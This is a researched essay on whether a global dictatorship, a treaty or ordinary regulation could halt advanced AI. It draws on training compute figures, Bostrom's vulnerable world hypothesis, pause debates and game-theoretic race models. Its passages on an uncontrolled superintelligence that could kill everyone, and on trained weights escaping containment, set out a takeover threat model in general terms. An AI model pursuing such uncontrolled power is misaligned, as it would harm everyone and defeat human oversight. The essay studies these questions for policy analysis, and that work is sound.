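# Could an authoritarian world government stop advanced AI, and why do the great powers promote it instead?

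## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Researchers, officials and campaigners disagree about whether any political authority could stop the development of advanced AI. Here, advanced AI means systems that match or exceed human experts in most intellectual work, including systems that could do AI research themselves. A common pessimistic argument is that a global dictatorship might be able to stop advanced AI, but no such dictatorship is coming, and the great powers that exist (for AI, chiefly the United States and China) are promoting the technology, so politics will not protect anyone from it.

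People who want a halt fear that companies will build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, before anyone knows how to control it, and that it could then kill everyone, as Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* puts the worry. Opponents doubt the danger, or expect a halt to delay enormous benefits, concentrate power over AI or cede ground to authoritarian rivals, costs that Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, takes seriously even though he wants governments to be able to restrain AI. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "SI" for AI in general, so an official who praises SI may have nothing superhuman in mind.)

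Written out in steps, the pessimistic argument looks like this:

1. An authoritarian government that ruled the whole world could stop advanced AI.
2. Having the power to stop it, that government would use the power. (People rarely say this part aloud, but without it the dictatorship is no help.)
3. Nothing short of such a government could do the job.
4. No such government is in prospect, because the leading states are racing to build AI.
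5. So there is no political route to a halt.

The question combines three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The first is capacity, or whether an authoritarian world government could find the chips, watch the researchers and keep trained models from spreading. The second is will, or whether its rulers would want to halt AI. The third is necessity, or whether a halt requires a world state with police powers or could be achieved by less drastic means.

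Whether a government could stop advanced AI, whether it would choose to, and whether stopping AI requires a world government are separate questions. A world dictator might be able to close every AI laboratory on earth but prefer to keep one open for the regime's own use. A frightened government might order a halt and fail to enforce it. And if a treaty between a few states would be enough, the absence of a world government does little to explain why AI hasn't been stopped, even if a world government could and would stop it.

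The great powers' promotion of AI is fairly strong evidence that their governments don't currently want to stop it. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes political leaders moving away from what advocates of a slowdown ask for: the US administration's AI Action Plan seeks to shield the industry from hard regulation, and President Trump has tried to prevent individual US states from regulating AI. Governments also refused calls to slow down in 2026. But this is little evidence about whether governments could stop AI, because those protecting the industry haven't tried to close it.

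Even as evidence about will, the record has limits. The United States and China are rivals, while a world state by definition would have no comparable rival. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, points out that a country may race only because it expects its competitor to race, and might prefer to go slowly if the competitor did the same. Will also depends on what officials believe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) warns that superintelligence would cause human extinction. Its online supplement *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?* reports one policy adviser's impression that, as of June 2025, members of Congress mostly did not believe the AI companies' own statements that they were working on superintelligence. This is only one person's impression and is more than a year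 old, but a government that promotes AI because it doesn't believe such statements differs from one that accepts the danger and continues anyway.

What governments do now affects their capacity to stop AI in one way. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments can lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it, for example because chips spread to places nobody tracks, or because someone trains a model too dangerous to have around. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group whose staff have drafted a treaty to halt AI, so he is not neutral about whether governments should act. But his argument depends on how companies make these systems, not on his view of what governments should do.

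### How a frontier model is made, copied and run

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Like nearly all current AI, it is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them. For practical purposes, the file of weights is the model, so anyone who has a copy can run it.

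An algorithm sets those numbers during training. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the process, developers first collect and clean an immense body of examples, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model makes a prediction about an example, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). In post-training, which uses less computing power and more human labour, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or answers to mathematics and coding problems that a computer can check. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

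An AI developer needs chips, data, good methods and people who understand them. Some of these would be much easier for a government to control than others. A hundred thousand chips fill a very large building and draw as much electricity as a town, whereas a method is an idea that researchers can publish in an afternoon.

Training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running one afterward (called inference) takes only a few, according to Barnett. The weights of the top openly downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a consumer portable hard drive. Ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights across many chips, and no one has found a way to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy is gone.

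This asymmetry affects what an authority would have to control more than any other feature of the technology does. An authority has to watch large clusters of chips if it acts before a dangerous model exists, but if it acts afterwards it has to worry about every small cluster and hard drive, and it may have no good options if the weights have leaked. Barnett therefore treats preventing training as far easier than containing a trained model.

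Two developments make even the easier task harder. One is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years. An authority that controlled chips but not research would have to find ever smaller clusters.

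Developers also now get more of their gains from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. They can also train a weaker "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a technique called distillation. Distillation can't advance the frontier on its own, since it needs a stronger model to copy, but it helps others catch up cheaply.

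### Two units of computing power

Proposals to restrict AI usually define their limits by computing power, or "compute". A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying 3.7 by 0.52. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. The largest training run in a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second without stopping, they would need around two billion years to match it. Newer models have probably used more. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

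An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed based on the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates the number of H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

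The two units are linked by how long the chips run. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts one H100 at 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips average half that speed in practice, 100,000 H100s could do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. Sixteen H100s, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would need about 2,000 years. A government might therefore hope to ignore small owners of AI chips, at least until methods improve.

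Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. They drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. OpenAI owns very little of this hardware and rents it from cloud companies, so an authority wanting to reach the chips would often have to go through those companies. The world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

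### Dictatorships, world states and treaties

A global dictatorship could be authoritarian without being totalitarian. In an authoritarian state, people cannot remove their rulers through free elections, and no independent court can check the rulers' power. A totalitarian state also tries to control private life, thought and association. The difference matters for AI because closing large data centres would require far less than totalitarian control, but policing what people do on their own computers might require it.

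A world state is a single authority able to make and enforce law everywhere, with no rival of comparable power. *World government* (Lu 2006) gives a looser definition: all humankind united under one common political authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arguably no world state has ever existed. Modern proponents have mostly wanted a peaceful federation or a worldwide democracy, reached by gradual reform of international institutions. So a state could be global without being authoritarian, or the reverse. A global dictatorship would have two separate advantages in stopping AI. Its global reach would leave developers with no foreign haven, an advantage a democratic world state would share, and its unchecked rule would let it override companies, voters and courts that object, which a democratic one could not do.

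Under a treaty, states remain sovereign. Each keeps its own army, police and courts and enforces the agreed rules at home. Because they have no common ruler, they rely on verification (checking that other parties are keeping to the agreement). Carlsmith notes that no international body holds the position a national government does at home, and he doubts that creating one with a monopoly on violence would be desirable even if it lowered the risk from AI. He points instead to existing tools such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, international nuclear inspections and export controls.

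A treaty can involve a good deal of coercion without creating a world state. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each have a veto on an executive council, and members would press outsiders to comply, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and going as far as disrupting a rogue AI project. This would not be a world state because at least two independent powers would remain, and either could block the other.

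Whether stopping advanced AI requires an authoritarian world government depends on whether a less authoritarian arrangement could hold. In his vulnerable world argument, the philosopher Nick Bostrom raises the possibility of technologies so destructive and so easy to make that only pervasive policing could contain them. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI has not reached that point. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* they argue that a ban imposed now would be no more invasive for ordinary people than controls on nuclear weapons technology, because cutting-edge AI still takes so many chips and so much electricity. But they concede that if chips and methods keep improving, people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a consumer laptop in ten years. How much policing a halt requires may therefore depend heavily on when it starts.

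### Pauses, halts and bans

The answer also depends on how long the halt lasts. A halt means an enforced stop to making AI more capable, while people keep using the systems they already have. A short pause lasts months or a few years and has a planned end. A long halt may last decades, until certain conditions are met, and a permanent ban has no end. The post *Deconfusing Pauses* distinguishes long moratoriums from slowing AI down, which a country can do through regulation and economic measures without necessarily waiting for the rest of the world.

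Public debate often mixes these up. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would impose a long halt. Its restrictions would stay in place until, among other things, researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Around the start of September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that combines a ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI. The Effective Altruism Forum lists it under *AI moratorium*.

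At the slow estimate of algorithmic progress, a factor of 3 a year, the number of chips needed to train a given model would fall by less than half during a six-month pause, and a government watching large data centres would hardly notice the difference. Over twenty years, the number would fall by a factor of more than three billion. That extrapolation shouldn't be taken literally, partly because progress would probably slow once money and talent left the field. But it explains why Barnett expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research as well as on chips. The worry about a police state is strongest for limits on research, so someone could reasonably think that a permanent ban might require a police state but a pause would not.

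## Philosophical arguments: does stopping AI require a world police state?

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gave the best-known argument that civilisation might need a police state to survive its own inventions. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

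His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. But suppose anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government that learned this could close every physics department, but some of the physicists it threw out would guess the secret, and scientists abroad would find it for themselves. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom expects many cities to go, after which the authorities use paid informants, frequent raids on homes and on-the-spot executions to keep the materials out of people's hands. He calls this the optimistic version. (In the pessimistic one, societies break up into nuclear civil wars.)

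The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least 15 percent of the world's population dying, or world GDP falling by more than half for over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

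- States can't police their territory well enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism gets states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many mostly want money, power or comfort, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

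Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and doesn't try to prove it, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Policing people and restraining states

A world police state combines two things, a world authority and intrusive policing, and Bostrom's classification of dangers helps to separate them.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What would prevent it |
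|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people cause it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Extremely effective policing of individuals |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer | Effective authority over states |
| 2b | A great many people each gain from a small harm, and the harms add up | Much worse global warming | Agreement between states, with fairly ordinary enforcement |
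| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, provided later users are cautious too |

Bostrom considers four ways of making a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals and governing states. He has little hope for the first two as general solutions, because stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, and changing motives fails against a Type 1 danger if one remaining fanatic is enough to cause disaster. But he favours giving up particular lines of research, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers. A halt to AI would be a limited restriction of this kind, so his case against stopping technology in general doesn't count against it. Somebody would still have to enforce the halt, and the dispute is about how much policing and world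 authority that would take.

Bostrom imagines extreme policing for Type 1. Everyone wears a neck device with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1 percent of world GDP.

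None of this would do much about a Type 2a danger, where the governments are the problem. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance might make such dangers worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's control over its own people. Restraining governments requires an authority that can order them to give up a weapon and send inspectors to check. That authority could be a set of powerful international institutions or a single dominant superpower. Some Type 1 dangers would require both domestic policing and an international authority, because a country that refused to police its citizens could become a haven for people other countries were trying to stop.

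Bostrom presents the freedom tag as an illustration, though readers often remember it as his recommendation. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government because he assumes people already know them well, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are weak. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. A world government could be a single point of failure. If a bad enough ideology captured it, the government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. He calls a surveillance system built in advance and kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". He claims only to have found one reason for stronger policing and governance, which others must weigh against the other considerations. He suggests starting with narrow measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely.

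The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the policing could defeat itself, because repression radicalises people and creeping totalitarianism would therefore enlarge the group the police were trying to stop. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so this is more a plausible mechanism than a finding. He would rather map possible technologies in advance and avoid inventing any that would be catastrophic. That helps little with AI, because people already know about the technology and disagree about whether it would be catastrophic.

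### Which kind of danger is AI?

Bostrom lists AI among the possible sources of Type 2a dangers. In a footnote he describes a race to superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or let a more reckless rival overtake it. This description fits AI in 2026 fairly well, since few companies and states can assemble the chips to train a frontier model. Preventing the danger then means restraining those few developers, which doesn't require watching what ordinary people do at home.

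If training became cheap, AI could become a Type 1 danger, even before anyone could build it. The more damage a single incident would do, the harder a technology can be to build and still count as Type 1. Bostrom gives the example of a germ that would kill billions and that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. He thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years of its discovery. If one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, AI would become a Type 1 danger once small firms could train one, well before it could be done on a laptop.

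Cheap AI would also be harder to police than cheap bombs in one respect. Only people with very unusual motives want to blow up a city, but someone hoping to get rich might train a dangerous AI after convincing themselves it was safe. The police would have to look for ambitious engineers as well as would-be mass murderers, who are far rarer.

AI could also be a Type 0 danger, if nearly everyone mistakenly believes it is safe. Bostrom defines these as dangers where the people in charge would go ahead even if they coordinated perfectly. A world government wouldn't help, because a world dictator who didn't believe in the danger would have no reason to stop.

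### The argument from tax havens and falling costs

In 2023 a group of forecasters, campaigners and others who all thought AI dangerous debated whether to pause it. According to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), they couldn't agree on what a pause meant, but they partly agreed on what a successful one would include. Governments would ban models above a certain size, such as those trained with more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4, and either leave smaller ones alone or regulate them. The AI researcher Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, cited Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) for the argument that an indefinite pause would probably require a world government.

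That argument compares a ban on AI to attempts to close tax havens. Governments share an interest in taxing capital, but any country that sets a low rate attracts money from the others, so havens survive repeated attempts to close them. A country that broke a ban on AI might gain far more than a tax haven does, perhaps becoming richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. As long as no authority stands above states, some state will be tempted to break the ban. Creating such an authority might mean going to war with countries that refused to join.

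The tax haven analogy is weak while training is expensive. An AI haven would need a huge stock of chips, which most countries would have to import, whereas a tax haven needs only some laws and a few banks. Powerful states would also have a much stronger reason to shut down an AI haven than to shut down a bank. A country that expects superintelligence to kill its own citizens has nothing to gain by building it first. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) questions the common view that coordination here must be incredibly hard, and notes that four of the people apparently caught in the race themselves call AI a huge and imminent risk to humanity. Still, the temptation to build superintelligence would be real if even one capable government thought the danger was small and the prize large.

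The other half of the argument is about cost. The human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and uses 12 watts, so a device that small and efficient can think as well as a human. Carlsmith estimates that the brain performs something like 10¹⁵ operations a second, which adds up to 10²⁴ operations in a billion seconds, or roughly the first 32 years of life. If an AI could eventually learn as efficiently as a person does, training a human-level system might take about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Sixteen H100 chips could do it in about four years.

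The price of computation has also halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban on chip production made chips ten times as expensive, prices would have to halve about 3.3 times to undo the increase (2³·³ ≈ 10). That would take about 7 years if they halved every two years, or about 10 if they halved every three. After that, people around the world could train AI as cheaply as before the ban.

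Methods improve faster than chips get cheaper. Barnett cites an estimate that in computer vision the compute needed for a given performance halved about every nine months, though with wide uncertainty. At that rate, better methods alone would cancel a tenfold price rise in two and a half years, or in just under two if combined with cheaper chips. Many of these improvements come from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping them would mean policing what people ordinarily regard as free speech. Barnett concludes that a global police state is plausibly the only way to sustain a halt for more than a few decades, but he admits this is uncertain and depends on how well humanity can coordinate.

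Two of these steps are weaker than they look. The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP is a guess about how good methods could become. Companies have since used hundreds of times as much compute on a single model, so the figure clearly didn't describe the methods they had in 2023. The calculation that a ban would lose its effect in 7 to 10 years assumes that chipmakers keep improving chips during the ban. If the halt also stopped work on better AI chips, the price of compute would probably fall much more slowly.

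Belrose is right that the leading proposals of 2023 left chips out, and she thinks including them would be politically difficult because the same chips have so many other uses. If chip price-performance kept doubling every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, it would be 16 times higher after a ten-year pause on software alone, and 256 times higher after twenty years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could make a sudden leap in capability, which she considers one of the most dangerous ways for AI to advance.

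### Would enforcement lead to permanent tyranny?

Belrose objects to a global pause because she thinks that governments are unlikely to achieve one and that the machinery needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent global tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe. She goes into much more detail about a pause that covers only some countries. In that case, she expects illegal laboratories to rent chips abroad, careless researchers to move to countries with looser rules, and hostility between the countries that pause and those that don't, which may end in war. For the danger of tyranny, she relies mostly on Barnett and another contributor to the debate, so her essay alone does little to show how likely tyranny is.

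*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is more useful because it compares different kinds of pause. If a leading company uses its head start to do more safety work, nobody has to enforce the pause, which ends when a competitor catches up. A moratorium by one government carries more risks, including that the work moves into the military. A strict international ban avoids some of those risks, but it could become permanent because AI development would have nowhere to continue, and the enforcement system might eventually lead towards global totalitarianism. Bostrom sees less risk in a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

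Bostrom isn't a neutral judge of long halts. He argues that, considering only the interests of people now alive, superintelligence could save most of them from ageing and disease, and waiting more than a few years is usually a mistake. But his comparison doesn't depend on that argument, because checking that a few enormous buildings are idle for a year takes far less power over society than preventing AI research everywhere for a century.

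History suggests that stopping a technology doesn't require tyranny. Ordinary regulation made new American nuclear plants uneconomic, and no plant started after 1978 went into service before the 2020s. Someone told this in 1978 might have predicted a war, an economic collapse or a police state, but the rest of society carried on. Several other technologies that sounded frightening have stalled in similarly undramatic ways. A field needs many things to flourish, including money, skilled people and a few cities where they gather, so a government can often stifle one without hunting down everybody who might work in it. A police state also isn't obviously more durable than a regulator. Any institution that is to last for centuries must persuade each new generation to keep it, and a police state won't maintain itself if even the elite come to hate it.

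This is a good reason to doubt that a halt must look dystopian, but the precedents mostly cover about 50 years and are weak evidence about 1,000. Reactors also never became something a graduate student could build at home. Regulators had an easier job when a technology's benefits were speculative, whereas governments halting AI now would be acting against an industry whose products people already use. The precedents therefore support ordinary regulation most strongly while frontier training remains expensive and concentrated.

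Some people also doubt that life without advanced AI would be tolerable. Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, but thought that if AI never came, humanity had a greater than 50 percent chance of being dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a century. He expects engineered diseases, stagnation and failing institutions to cause this. Both figures are rough personal guesses, and the history of stalled technologies does not particularly support the one about a world without AI. They are also a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a pause, and Alexander himself thought short, well-designed pauses could help.

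### Banning the data centres and banning the ideas

Yudkowsky and Soares think a ban made now could leave ordinary life alone. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they also point out that governments already regulate an enormous number of things and have banned dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. The ban they want would apply to governments too, so no state would be allowed to build superintelligence for itself.

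They seem right about large training runs, since inspecting a hundred-megawatt data centre doesn't require anyone to search homes or read private messages. But they also want to ban research into more powerful and efficient AI algorithms, which is harder to compare with ordinary regulation. *Why a research ban?*, another page of the supplement, gives their reasons. A single paper in 2017 described the algorithm that made today's language models practical, and a few more breakthroughs of that kind might make powerful AI trainable on consumer hardware. They concede that the controls would then have to become onerous and would fail sooner anyway.

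They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking, and that some researchers might share results through underground networks. But they argue that a ban on publishing new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all companies, leaving police and intelligence agencies to deal with the rest. The 99.9 percent figure is a guess. If a million people had the necessary skills, the remaining 0.1 percent would be a thousand people. A large police force could watch that many, but it would first have to identify them, which could involve monitoring many others.

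The United States has tried to ban ideas without becoming a police state, with mixed results. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom notes that since 1946 American law has classified information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment someone thinks of it, whoever that person is. He also notes that several US agencies tried to block the publication and use of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s, but failed. AI methods are more like encryption than bomb designs, because many people have legitimate uses for them and can often test them on ordinary computers.

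A more direct objection to controlling AI chips is that they are general-purpose, so a government that wants to allow harmless uses and prevent dangerous ones may have to monitor what people do with them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their ban to controls on nuclear materials, but uranium has only two main uses in quantity, bombs and electricity, so a government can monitor it without monitoring everyone who uses the electricity. Whoever runs the system for chips controls a resource on which much of the economy depends, and could use it to entrench their own power, especially in a country whose democratic institutions are already weakening. On this view, a draconian halt meant to prevent a permanent disaster from AI could lead to permanent authoritarian rule instead.

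The seriousness of this objection depends on the design. Limiting how many AI chips anyone can connect reveals little about what people do with them, compared with monitoring every computation. If one agency decides who may use the chips that already exist, it also gains control over existing AI systems, including the kind of software that could interpret the recordings from a freedom tag. Destroying surplus chips would leave less to seize, as would requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can see sensitive data. Bostrom calls this second approach "structured transparency" but leaves open how likely it is to work in practice.

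### What a long halt would have to stop

Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly training gets cheaper during a halt, and the rates from the 2023 debate show why. If a frontier model costs $500 million to train today, serious policing of individuals might become necessary only once someone can train an equivalent model for $5,000. On those assumptions, the cost has to fall by a factor of 100,000, or about 16.6 halvings.

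| What keeps improving during the halt | Time until the cost falls from $500 million to $5,000 |
|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 9 to 10 years |
| Methods only | 12 to 13 years |
| Chips only | 33 to 50 years |
| Neither | It doesn't fall |

The exact years deserve little trust. The rate for methods comes from one branch of AI, and nobody knows how much compute a truly dangerous system would need. But the pattern is informative. Stopping improvements in chips while research continues gains only about three years. Stopping research while chips improve gains decades. The part of a halt that most resembles a police state is therefore also the part that does most to keep training expensive. (This assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate without large clusters to test them on, which is itself in dispute.)

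A halt of two or three years doesn't need a research ban to prevent people from building advanced AI on home computers, and judging by these arguments, it doesn't need a police state either. But governments would probably have to restrict research to sustain a halt for several decades, and Barnett is right that this would limit what people are normally free to say and publish.

But he is too quick to conclude that a long halt requires a global police state, because the restrictions wouldn't have to work perfectly. If chips stopped improving and underground researchers kept advancing methods at a tenth of the earlier rate, the cost of training would take about 125 years to fall to $5,000. Bostrom's Type 1 dangers require near-perfect policing because one success is enough to cause a disaster. But while training still costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a clever idea that escapes the censors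 is only a small step towards a disaster, and governments have time to respond.

That margin shrinks if governments start late. If they waited until a small firm could train a dangerous model, they would have to find every such firm at once, in every country, and a single failure might be fatal. Alexander says that once people can train an AI on any computer, governments must ban all computing, restrict it to ever more primitive machines, or accept that AI is going to happen. He still thought a pause could delay that choice by a few decades.

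## Models of incentives: would a ruler without rivals stop AI?

A world government able to police AI research would still have to want to halt it. People who expect it to want this usually reason that governments build AI mainly because other governments might build it first, so a ruler without rivals would have much less reason to do so. Simple models can't predict a particular ruler's behaviour, but they can test this reasoning and show which beliefs and rewards would change the decision.

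### How competition selects technologies

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition forces societies to adopt new technologies. He was answering an old argument that technology doesn't determine history because people can choose whether to use it. Everyone can ignore a new technology until one group uses it to gain an advantage, he said. The others then have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

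In Dafoe's theory this selection happens at several levels. Two people can decide between themselves what to build, but if they want it to spread, they have to compete for money. A society that does well economically may still fall to a neighbour with a better army. Dafoe's thesis put the natural environment above all of these levels, because a society can beat its neighbours and still fail to sustain itself. People who fear an AI race similarly expect that the methods that beat a rival this year could kill everybody later.

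Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years. They gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe says Japan lost the technology, which is probably too strong, but it did fall far behind. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannons and promised to return in a year with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan's new rulers set out to learn every industrial art the West had.

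For two centuries the sea left Japan's shoguns with almost no rivals, so they could hold back guns, though useful, until a stronger outsider arrived. A world state would have no outsiders. But the shoguns had a selfish reason to suppress guns, which fitted badly into a society with samurai at the top, whereas a modern dictator might expect AI to strengthen his position.

*Technological Change and the International System*, a statistical study of the past two hundred years, found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states. According to Poliscidata's summary, the changes in the distribution of power came before the changes in adoption, as one would expect if competition were the cause. This suggests that a world state, the extreme case of concentrated power, would be slow to adopt new technology. It's weak evidence that a world state would stop AI,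 though, because the data include no world state and a country that adopts a technology slowly still adopts it.

Dafoe admits to a difficulty with his theory. Wars are rare, so competition mostly affects leaders through their expectations of what a rival might do, and a critic watching them can say that they are really acting on an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. Which description is right hardly matters for most purposes, but it matters a lot here, because a world state would remove the fear of rivals, while a belief in technological greatness could survive in it indefinitely.

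### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show how rivalry affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

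A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model assumes that the teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The simplest version is the one where teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Suppose there are *n* teams, all at the same safety level, and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting someone else win, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it also takes an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*, so it loses ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

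*s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows. It rises with µ, which measures how widely the teams' skills vary, because skimping on precautions rarely changes who wins when the differences in skill are large.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. If µ is 1, a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as it would from the largest possible lead in skill. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

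| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The surprising result is that ignorance is safest. A team that knows it is weak can make up for it by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. (Adding teams isn't always worse. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, a larger field makes it less likely that a weak, reckless team wins.)

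The paper doesn't discuss a team with no competitors, but its assumptions imply that such a team would choose complete safety (*s* = 1), because it wins however slowly it goes and gains nothing by cutting safety. This supports the idea that rivalry makes AI more dangerous, but not the idea that a ruler without rivals would halt AI, because no team in the model can decline to build it. The model also assumes that any team can make AI completely safe by going slowly enough. Most people who want a halt doubt this, and if they are right, a ruler would have to either accept some risk of catastrophe or go without advanced AI.

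### Two states that can race or halt

An example with invented numbers adds that choice. Two states each decide whether to race or halt. If both halt, each gets 0. If a race ends without a catastrophe, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −50. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If either state races, there is a probability *q* of a catastrophe in which each loses 1,000.

At *q* = 5%, a state that races alone gets 100 with probability 95% and −1,000 with probability 5%, which averages out at 95 − 50 = 45. The other outcomes work the same way:

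| What happens | Payoff to a state if *q* = 5% | Payoff to a state if *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 |
| It races and the other halts | 45 | −120 |
| It halts and the other races | −98 | −240 |
| Both race | −26 | −180 |

When the risk is 5%, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other halts, racing yields 45 instead of 0, and if the other races, it yields −26 instead of −98. So both race and get −26 each, although they would each get 0 if both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to halt isn't enough, because each state would do better by breaking it. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for cheating.

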